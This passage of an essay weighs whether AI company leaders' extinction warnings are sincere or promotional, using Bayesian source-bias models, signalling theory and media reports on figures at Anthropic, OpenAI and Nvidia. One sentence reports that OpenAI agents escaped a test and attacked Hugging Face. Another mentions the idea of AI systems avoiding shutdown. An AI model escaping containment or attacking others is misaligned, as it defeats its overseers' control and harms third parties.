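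Voters seem to make a similar correction for newspapers. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, assume that a newspaper endorses a candidate when its information about him is favourable enough, and that the threshold is lower for the party it prefers. Readers learn only that the information met the threshold. Knight and Chiang estimate that the *New York Times* had a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000. In their model, endorsing the Republican would have moved its readers' estimate of the candidates nine times as far as endorsing the Democrat did.

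One study tested whether surprising newspaper endorsements persuade more readers than predictable ones. It used interviews that pollsters had conducted with about 32,000 newspaper readers before or after their papers endorsed a presidential candidate in 2000 or 2004. Predictable endorsements, such as the *New York Times* backing Al Gore, persuaded less than 1 per cent of a paper's readers, while surprising ones from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3 per cent.

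However, Knight and Chiang calculated these percentages from a single effect fitted to all the newspapers, rather than measuring each one's influence separately. That effect became less certain when they allowed support to follow its own trend among each newspaper's readers. The published version, *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011), also reports their main finding that less predictable endorsements have more influence.

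### A mechanic who is a friend of the seller

A listener can do more with a number than believe it or ignore it. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked students to value hypothetical used cars. The students saw a car's "blue book" price (the standard price for its model, age and mileage), an estimate from someone who had inspected the car, or both. The inspector was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and knew a little, a fair amount or a great deal about cars.

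Birnbaum and Stegner compared three ideas about how people might correct for bias. People might work out a value first and then adjust it, in which case the estimator's expertise should not affect the size of the correction. They might treat the bias as a separate piece of information, which should matter less as expertise grows. Or they might correct the estimate itself before combining it with everything else. The third idea gives this formula, in which A, B and C are weights:

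judged value = [A × initial impression + B × blue book price + C × (estimate + correction for bias)] ÷ (A + B + C)

C is larger for an expert, and it multiplies both the estimate and the correction for bias. Bias should therefore matter more when the source is an expert, and it did in all five experiments. The table gives the best-fitting values for 70 students' judgments of a fair price, with the weight of the blue book price set to 1.

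| Who estimated the car at $500 | What the estimate counted as | Weight if an expert mechanic | Weight if an ordinary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the buyer | $538 | 2.63 | 0.76 |
| Independent | $502 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| Friend of the seller | $459 | 2.77 | 0.84 |

These figures imply that students would value a car with a blue book price of $450 about $56 higher if the $500 estimate came from a mechanic who was the buyer's friend than if it came from a mechanic who was the seller's friend. If the estimates came from ordinary drivers instead of mechanics, the difference would be about $32.

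The students treated bias as an exaggeration of roughly fixed size. They subtracted $33 from the seller's friend's estimate when he said $300 and $49 when he said $700. This correction is enough to make an unexpected estimate more persuasive. If the seller's friend says the car is worth only $400, his estimate counts as $364, so it lowers the price more than the same estimate from the buyer's friend, which counts as $430.

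The augmentation principle might lead us to expect that people also give an estimate extra weight because it goes against the speaker's bias. Birnbaum and Stegner described their evidence for this as "suggestive, but by no means conclusive". They also found that an independent expert generally carried more weight than a biased one. In their example, a scientist at a nuclear power company who calls reactors unsafe might change people's minds more than an unbiased scientist would, but do less to reduce the influence of other information.

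The formula may explain why Amodei's expertise hasn't settled the argument about him. One listener expects an AI company to understate the danger and corrects his warning upwards, while another expects it to exaggerate and corrects downwards. If both consider him an expert, they give their corrected versions more weight and end up further apart than they would after the same warning from a non-expert.

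### Judging the speaker and the danger together

The students knew whose friend the mechanic was. Amodei's listeners have to work out his motive, and the warning is part of their evidence.

The listener who thinks the probability of danger is 0.2 may not be able to tell whether the speaker is the reluctant one or the promoter. If she gives each a probability of 0.5, she should expect a warning with probability 0.75 if the danger is real (halfway between 0.6 and 0.9) and 0.475 if it isn't (halfway between 0.05 and 0.9). The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the warning raises her probability of danger only to about 0.28.

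The warning changes her view of the speaker much more. Given her doubts about the danger, a reluctant speaker had only a 0.16 chance of warning her (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), while a promoter had a 0.9 chance. After hearing the warning, she should put the probability that the speaker is a promoter at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.16), or about 0.85.

Other listeners can agree with her about all of this except how likely the danger was to begin with.

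| Probability of danger before the warning | Probability of danger after it | Probability that the speaker is a promoter, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All three listeners started with the same view of the speaker, heard the same words and reasoned correctly, but they now disagree about his motive. A reluctant speaker hardly ever warns when there is no danger, so a listener who is confident there is no danger needs another explanation for the warning. On these assumptions, someone like Ng has good reason to be nearly sure that the talk is public relations.

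All three listeners become more suspicious of the speaker because a promoter warns so readily. If a promoter warned with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9, a listener whose belief started at 0.02 would still become more suspicious, and would think the speaker a promoter with probability 0.87. But a listener whose belief started at 0.9 would trust him more after the warning, and her probability that he is a promoter would fall from 0.5 to 0.42.

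Economists have made a similar argument about newspapers. Knight and Chiang describe a model by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) in which readers who want accurate news think a newspaper is better informed when its reports fit what they already believe.

This reasoning is sound as long as the sceptic uses the warning only once. She began at 0.02, and should end at about 0.03 and think the speaker is probably a promoter. If she then dismisses the warning on the grounds that promoters' warnings are worthless, she will end up barely above 0.02. This second step is circular, because she distrusts the speaker on the basis of her doubts about the danger.

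Evidence about the speaker's motives can also fail to resolve a disagreement between listeners. Suppose private notes prove that he isn't a promoter. The listener who began at 0.2 should now go to 0.75, but the one who began at 0.02 should only go to about 0.2. They still disagree because they started with different beliefs about the claim itself.

In these examples a warning can't make the danger seem less likely, because neither speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger. A listener might reasonably think that some companies are more likely to warn in that case, for example because they talk up the power of their systems when the systems disappoint. If she were sure enough that she was hearing from such a company, its warning should reassure her. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) finds scenarios of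 this kind in politics. Some voters come to like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him, and the paper shows that this can happen even when voters are rational.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The promoter can warn as often as he likes because he loses nothing by warning. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey of experiments, *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe such messages as having no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The messages matter only through what the listener decides to do.

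Cheap talk can be informative even when the speaker and listener have somewhat different interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this case for a speaker who knows more than the listener. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

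Suppose danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 10 points above the truth. If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would add 10 to each, so she can't believe them. But she can believe him if he says only "low" for levels below 30 and "high" for levels above. She then estimates 15 or 65, the midpoints of those ranges. When the true level is 30, he would like her to think 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so he has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. If he wanted her estimate to be at least 25 points too high, no such line would exist and she could learn nothing from him.

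According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything he knows, while one whose gain is exactly her loss can tell her nothing useful. So a listener who knows that the speaker gave up nothing to issue a warning should ask how closely his interests match hers.

A costly signal can carry information even when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how, using education as an example. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and he can't tell them apart. Education doesn't improve their work, but each unit costs less able workers 1 and abler workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. An abler worker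 would have 1.25 left, so he gets the education. The employer can then tell them apart, and his belief that education indicates ability proves correct.

The scheme works only because education costs one kind of worker more than the other. If it cost them all the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A listener who hears that a speaker lost money by giving a warning therefore needs to know whether that loss would have deterred a promoter. Both might lose the same amount, but a sincere speaker also gains a better chance of preventing the disaster, which he values.

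Spence wrote about people who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A chief executive speaks in public all the time, and a false alarm may hurt their reputation later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range and facts that the listener can verify, which the speaker can withhold but not falsify, as the other. Amodei's speech to the Security Council falls somewhere in between, and a test result that an outside laboratory can repeat is closer to the verifiable end.

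### When a sacrifice proves only sincerity

Suppose a man takes a costly step, such as giving up a valuable stake in a company, with probability 0.1 if he believes in the danger and 0.005 if he doesn't. The step is then evidence that he sincerely believes in it, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. But suppose people like him are prone to alarm, and believe in the danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.5 if it isn't.

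If the danger is real, the probability that he takes the step is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.081. If it isn't real, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0525. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. A listener who began with a 0.2 probability of danger should raise her probability that he means it from 0.56 to 0.96, but raise her probability of danger only to about 0.28.

A bigger sacrifice would hardly raise her probability further. Even if it proved beyond doubt that he believed what he said, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and her probability would rise only to 0.29.

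Knowledge bias and reporting bias have separate places in this calculation. If the danger affects what a speaker does only through what he believes, then:

P(act if danger) − P(act if no danger) = [P(act if he believes) − P(act if he doesn't)] × [P(he believes if danger) − P(he believes if no danger)]

P stands for probability, and the act can be a statement or a sacrifice. A complete reporting bias makes the first bracket zero, because the speaker would act the same way whatever he thought. A complete knowledge bias makes the second bracket zero, because he would think the same thing whatever the facts. In either case the act is no evidence about the danger. A sacrifice can address a suspected reporting bias, because a disbeliever is less likely to make one, but it doesn't address a suspected knowledge bias.

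Evidence about how the man came to his belief changes the second bracket. Suppose he had spent years dismissing such fears, so that the probability of his believing in the danger if it weren't real is 0.1. The same step now has a likelihood ratio of about 5.6 and should raise the listener's probability that the danger is real from 0.2 to 0.58. The lawyer with industrial ties who wanted to protect the river was this kind of speaker.

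Several people taking the same step is stronger evidence than one person taking it only if they reached their beliefs separately. If five alarm-prone people took the costly step after forming their views independently, the listener should raise her probability from 0.2 to about 0.69. If all five had got the belief from the same friend, so that either all of them held it or none did, she should still raise it only to about 0.29.

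### Where real listeners differ

Montanari and Nunnari's participants had all the information they needed to apply Bayes' rule, but they changed their beliefs too much when an expert said what his bias predicted and too little when he said the opposite. Even in the version where they did best, about one guess in seven was still blue after the expert biased toward blue had said "red", which should have made them certain the answer was red. This is compatible with the experiments in which surprising speakers were more persuasive, because people can change their beliefs in the right direction but not by enough.

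The participants also had trouble choosing an expert. When the red expert was more reliable, they consulted him about three-quarters of the time, even if the urn held eight blue balls and his answer should never have changed their guess. They seem to have simply asked whichever expert was right more often.

Birnbaum and Stegner's students corrected less for bias on their own side. In the last experiment, 60 students valued each car as an adviser to the buyer, as an adviser to the seller and as a neutral judge. When advising the buyer, they added about $9 to an estimate from the buyer's friend and took $34 off one from the seller's friend. When advising the seller, they added $24 and took off $15. Bayes' rule allows different people to disagree about who is biased, but here the same students changed their corrections when only their role had changed.

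Listeners may also prefer one explanation to a mixture. The listener who thinks the speaker is a promoter with probability 0.85 should keep the other 0.15 in mind. If she follows Shaklee and Fischhoff's principle of minimal causation, she will settle on promotion and ignore the rest. The error is small at first, since her belief only falls back from 0.28 to 0.2. But if she is certain of the motive, she cannot revise her view, so the private notes that should have raised her belief to 0.75 will have no effect.

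The calculation also leaves out disapproval of the speaker. Listeners may think worse of a speaker who panders, as the students did of the lawyer, than of one who is honestly one-sided.

The hardest part for an actual listener is estimating the probabilities. She can't rerun history to see how often the head of an AI company would warn of catastrophe if there were no danger. If she thinks he would do it 5 times in 100, his warning should make her much more likely to believe in the danger. If she thinks he would do it 90 times in 100, it should barely change her belief. Which figure is closer depends largely on whether such a warning helps or hurts the company.

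## Which position serves an AI developer's interest

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks that this would be absurd and that some AI companies already talk this way. He asks them to stop the "doom trolling".

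We can't use Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory to determine whether truck owners should believe such a report, because the theory takes listeners' expectancies as given. In their experiments, a line or two about the speaker gave most participants the same expectancy. But some listeners expect AI companies to reassure the public, while others expect them to boast about the power of their products.

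People can learn either expectancy from other industries. Anyone who remembers how long cigarette companies denied the dangers of smoking will expect a company to hide the harm it does. Others learned from cryptocurrency to expect hype. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi that the mainstream media have "PTSD from the crypto era", when grand promises came to little and fraud was common. When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing, and she thinks this suspicion is becoming a bias of its own.

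Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost every version of AI companies' pitch sounds suspicious. If they promise a vastly more powerful AI, people ask why they are racing to build it. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars, critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. When listeners have a cynical explanation for anything a company might say, no position it takes will surprise them.

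An AI developer also has several audiences, which can react differently to the same message. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* describes talk of immensely powerful, even dangerous, AI as effective for raising money but frightening to consumers. Investors and customers could both hear Amodei's warning to the Security Council, so a listener judging whether it served Anthropic has to guess which effect was larger.

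### How a warning could pay

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google.

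Critics attacked it the same day. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of them meant well. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who noticed that the statement did not call for a pause in development. Signing it therefore obliged nobody to do anything, which makes it close to cheap talk. (Hinton's signature was just as cheap, but he had no AI company to promote.)

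The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already named part of what the critics disliked. In 2021 he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads companies' inflated claims about their technology. His main target was outside critics who believe a start-up's account of its powers and add only that the consequences will be terrible. A company that warns about itself doesn't quite fit the definition, but it can supply the inflated claims. If it exaggerates a danger and a newspaper then denounces the danger, both have told readers that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

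The simplest way a warning could benefit an AI developer is by advertising what its product can do. An AI that can wipe out civilisation, Serazio jokes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) finds the same kind of advertising in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and failures. These cards resemble the lists of side effects that drug companies must publish, but AI companies publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model but omitted the prompts and interventions people had used to help it.

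An honest company would also volunteer its failures, so the existence of the cards proves little. The omission is better evidence for the critics, because it made GPT-4 look more independent than it was.

However, Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encourage people to let AI organise their book clubs and write their children's fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold subscriptions, we would expect companies to use it in their paid advertising.

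Other fears sell AI better than the fear of human extinction does. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and observes that executives who used to talk about threats to civilisation now talk about AI as a job killer. A firm that fears its competitors will replace their staff with AI can respond by buying AI too, but buying it would not protect anyone from extinction.

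Talk of extinction may work better on investors than on customers. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and suggests that only the most powerful technology in history could justify so much capital. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. By that argument, the danger is a reason to fund Anthropic, which raised 30 billion dollars in February 2026. But investors had other reasons to invest, including the company's revenue, so the sum doesn't show that fear attracted any of the money.

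The newsletter *Big Technology* argues that warnings are bad for investment because companies have to grow fast to justify their valuations, and politicians are using the warnings to demand hearings and pauses. It concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claims that the companies' bankers want the fear toned down before shares go on sale. If so, the bankers think fear makes the shares harder to sell, at least to the general public.

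Talk of doom might also attract staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that it helps AI companies "recruit certain types of folks". This seems plausible, since engineers may find it more exciting to work on what they think is the most dangerous technology in the world than on ordinary software. But the tactic is risky, because people who join out of fear may later quit and talk to the press.

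### Warnings and regulation

In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode agrees with Ng that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives would help write and that would burden smaller and foreign competitors. The Financial Express reports that some venture capitalists similarly accuse the market leaders of wanting a slowdown to keep their lead.

Other critics think that warnings help AI companies avoid regulation. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes talk of danger as an old tactic that helps to hold off regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares this tactic with one that cigarette executives chose at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, when they decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead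 protect themselves by flooding the public with warnings about possible future risks.

A warning can both encourage regulation and prevent it only if it encourages one kind and prevents another. A company might welcome licences for future systems, which only rich firms could afford, but resist rules about the data it uses today. The writer Robert Bateman thought he saw this in Altman, who had talked of leaving the European market over proposed disclosure rules shortly before he signed the extinction statement.

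California's Senate Bill 1047 provided a partial test in 2024. It would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe, and Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Their opposition counts against the idea that frightened companies were begging for rules, although OpenAI said it preferred federal ones. It counts less against Bode's view, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals had no reason to support a bill that would have applied to the largest developers and spared most of their small competitors.

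Critics who think warnings prevent regulation are usually concerned about present harms. Baker lists biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and resource use, and Marx considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat than rogue AI. Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, predicted that the 2023 signatories would never sign a similar document about harms that AI companies already cause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

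To show that the warnings distract people, a critic would need to find regulators who neglected present harms because of the warnings. The warnings could also have the opposite effect. According to *Big Technology*, researchers' warnings may well lead to pauses in building data centres, which would do more for Marx's cause than for Anthropic's.

### Why a warning could be honest

People worried that AI could cause extinction before there was any money in it. That history doesn't fit well with the science writer Philip Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself imposed the story. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concern goes back decades and that it is "demonstrably false" to call it a corporate PR stunt, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate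 to promote their products. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that the two told Altman and Elon Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and dangerous.

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell yet, but he co-founded OpenAI later that year as a more responsible way to develop AI, so even then the fear may have helped to justify another AI laboratory. The idea's long history shows that companies didn't invent it, but not why a particular company repeats it now.

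A better argument for honesty is that the leaders of most large technology companies, with the obvious exception of Musk, play down the danger. If alarm were good for business, they would have had the same reason to spread it. But Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving.

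A critic can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic had more to gain than Microsoft and Amazon from making the future sound enormous. In 2023 Microsoft and Amazon could rely on income from office software and deliveries, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to pay for machines that did not exist yet. This is a fair reply, but a critic who makes it concedes that alarm isn't generally a good way to sell technology. The reply also doesn't explain why a company would describe that future as deadly when it could impress investors with cures and profits.

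Warnings are also risky for the people who give them. Several AI chief executives have told Axios privately that they fear a backlash strong enough to power a "ban AI" movement by 2028. If executives who fear this keep warning people in order to promote their products, they seem to be doing it poorly. They may just be short-sighted, since a company that needs money this year might accept some trouble with voters two years later. Companies often misjudge advertising campaigns, so a backlash wouldn't show that the warnings weren't meant as promotion.

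Executives' private remarks should be more revealing than their public ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he has heard the same people express fear in private. A promoter would express fear in public and sound calmer in private. *If Anyone Builds It* describes one occasion when Altman fit Coxon's description. Addressing Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not the threat he had written about in 2015. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. Neither a steady wish to frighten people nor a steady wish to calm them explains both choices, so he may have been adjusting his words to each audience.

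### Hubinger's estimate

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 9 September 2026 he agreed with Coxon in a public post, which appears in TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns after warning AI race could*. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low.

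Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely saw the post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. People who expect companies to reassure them saw a blunder, while those who expect companies to exaggerate saw a plan.

The details of Hubinger's post suggest that it was a gaffe rather than a pitch. In the pitch that Axios describes, danger helps a company because it implies that only a few firms can build AI safely, but Hubinger said that his own firm doesn't know how to. An advertiser might claim that his product could destroy the world, but he would probably also claim to have it under control. On the other hand, a warning about future machines gives customers little reason to avoid the model they already use, so Hubinger's post was less damaging than Ford's imaginary report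 about trucks already on the road.

Others responded to the number itself. Hinton, who has estimated 10 to 20 per cent, told the BBC that a figure above 10 per cent was not unreasonable. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning. *Big Technology* calls all such estimates guesswork that looks like mathematics because it is expressed as a percentage.

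This last criticism is right that the number isn't based on data, since nobody has observed how often civilisations survive building superintelligence. But a person without data can still have a degree of belief, and "above 10 per cent" describes Hubinger's more precisely than "possible" would. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Hubinger meant that, listeners should not treat the figure as the result of a calculation, nor should they find it reassuring, since most people would refuse to board a plane whose safety was that uncertain.

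### Sincere but mistaken

A listener who believes Hubinger is sincere but wrong suspects a knowledge bias. This interpretation is easy to overlook when critics and defenders are arguing about marketing, but it may be the best one for someone who doubts the danger, because it doesn't require her to suppose that hundreds of researchers, including people with no shares to sell, are all telling the same lie.

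Bode distinguishes scheming executives from engineers who read a lot of science fiction and frighten themselves with their "own algorithmic card tricks". Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

Selection is one thing that could make insiders' opinions less reliable than they look. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* explains why someone who fears AI might help to build it. She may think that nobody can make AI safe without working on it, or that it would be better for a careful company to build it first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced that risk. People with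 such views will gather at laboratories that advertise their concern for safety.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers fear extinction, and that a safety-minded laboratory hires 45 of them and 45 of the other 900. Half of its staff would then fear extinction, compared with a tenth of the field. A visitor who assumed the staff were typical of the field would overestimate the share of worried experts by a factor of five, even if the laboratory had changed nobody's mind.

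The other is reinforcement. Much of the early discussion of extinction took place in Yudkowsky's online community. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* recalls that he once deleted a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who hadn't helped to create it, because several members had suffered nightmares and nervous breakdowns. A group that takes an idea this seriously may not notice its weak points. If many researchers got their fear from the same books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, though the magazine rightly adds that belonging to a niche community doesn't disqualify anyone as a serious thinker.

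After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that selection is a serious problem, and Palisade admits this. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

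In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a wider group of researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the average was 18 per cent, so the concern is not confined to a few safety teams. The question was broader than Hubinger's estimate, however, because humanity could survive such a loss of power. Only 1,489 people replied, about a tenth of those contacted, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

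Laboratories also employ sceptics. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to people who doubted the warnings and had worked for companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC report, says that some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the renewed fear was exaggerated, because it came with so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

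Their doubts are informative because they had worked at such companies. If the labs' private knowledge made the danger obvious, it would be hard to find an insider who laughed at it. But neither the BBC's sceptics nor Palisade's worriers are a random sample, and some of the sceptics may have worked on products that taught them little about the most advanced systems. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a company that researches AI safety, attributed the jokes partly to how old the warnings are. An insider may laugh at a warning because he has heard it before, so his laughter doesn't show that he thinks it false.

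According to Axios, the large laboratories use new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. This gives their staff an advantage in judging how fast AI is improving. The advantage doesn't last long, however, and whatever the signatories of 2023 had seen by then should no longer be a secret. It also doesn't extend to the claim about extinction. Hubinger fears a superintelligence that nobody has built, so he too has to extrapolate, though from slightly newer evidence.

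Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least worried. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

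Field's result shows that familiarity and worry go together in this sample, but not which produces the other. Experts who dismiss the danger may not have met the arguments for it. But people may also study the arguments because they are already worried, or stop reading early because they find them silly. Similarly, people who know a great deal about angels are presumably more likely to believe in them, but few atheists would think this a reason to reconsider. A better test would teach the concepts to a random half of a group of experts unfamiliar with them, then compare the two halves.

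### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A single public warning fits all three explanations, but they imply different things about what else the speaker does and what other people find.

| What to look for | If the warning is promotion | If it is honest and correct | If it is sincere but mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says in private | Less alarming than in public | At least as alarming | At least as alarming |
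| Facts that embarrass the company | It leaves them out | It includes them | It includes them |
| Rules that bind the company and spare its rivals | It opposes them | It supports workable ones | It supports workable ones |
| What happens when calm becomes more profitable | The warnings fade | The warnings continue | The warnings continue |
| What well-informed people with no stake conclude | They need not agree | Most come to agree | Most remain unconvinced |

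Most of these observations can only expose a promoter, because someone who is sincerely mistaken usually behaves like someone who is right. To find out whether sincere researchers are mistaken, a listener has to look at how informed outsiders judge their arguments and, better still, at the arguments themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* argues forcefully that the profit in talking about a danger has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

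Even the tests for promotion can mislead, because an honest company may stop giving warnings under pressure from lawyers or oppose a badly written law for good reasons. Coxon's report of private fear and Hubinger's admission about alignment are evidence of sincerity. The omissions from GPT-4's system card are evidence of promotion, and OpenAI's opposition to the California bill is weaker evidence of it. These are different people at two companies, so the same explanation may not apply to all of them.

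### When executives reassure

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and says there is "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. In Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, he says that frightening people is unnecessary and irresponsible, and compares an AI agent that misbehaves to a car or a jet engine that needed more testing. Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 manifesto that fears about AI are overstated and that control by a single company or government is the greater danger.

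These statements deserve the same suspicion as warnings. Huang sells much of the hardware that AI runs on, so he could lose orders in a slowdown. Zuckerberg's company supports open AI models, which anyone can download, and strict safety rules could threaten those models. A listener who already expects businessmen to defend their sales should therefore learn little from these statements.

A sceptic who thinks that alarm about AI is advertising should expect it to help sell Nvidia's chips too. Huang would then be speaking against his interest when he offers reassurance, and would deserve extra credit for it. To avoid this conclusion, the sceptic has to say that some companies profit from alarm and others from reassurance. That may well be true, but he can then no longer dismiss a warning simply because an AI company gave it. He has to show that this particular company, given its products and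 investors, gains from alarm.

Huang said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, so he didn't invent his confidence for the present argument. That passes one test for sincerity, but he could be sincere and mistaken. Someone who thinks of AI as an engineering problem is more likely to make a career of selling the machines for it, and he will meet many people there who think the same. If safety teams attract fearful people, sales departments presumably attract confident ones in the same way.

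Huang's forecast also contradicts Hubinger's less than it seems to, because Huang's covers the period to 2030 and Hubinger's covers a decade. A person could consistently think extinction is almost impossible by 2030 and 10 per cent likely by 2036. Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade is much harder to reconcile with Huang's "zero chance".

Clément Delangue is a more surprising source of reassurance. He runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026 after they escaped from a test, and he called the attack a turning point for cybersecurity. He has still publicly opposed predictions of doom and the claim that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, although we might expect the victim to be frightened, or at least to want others to fear a competitor's product. But Hugging Face distributes open models, so he shares some of Zuckerberg's reasons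 to resist strict rules. A listener who knew only about the attack would find his reassurance more credible than one who also knew about his business.

### Executives, employees and those who have left

People at the same AI company can have different interests. A chief executive has to please investors, customers and governments, and any statement about danger may affect all of them. Hubinger doesn't have to raise 30 billion dollars, but he has a salary and colleagues to think about. As the head of a safety team, he also has a reason to consider safety important, because his team's budget and standing may depend on it.

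A listener who thinks of Hubinger as Anthropic's employee will therefore be surprised by his statement that the company has no plan, but if she thinks of him as someone who has chosen to spend his career on the dangers of AI, she will expect him to be worried. His post can reduce her suspicion that he says what suits his employer without reducing her suspicion that his work has made him see danger everywhere.

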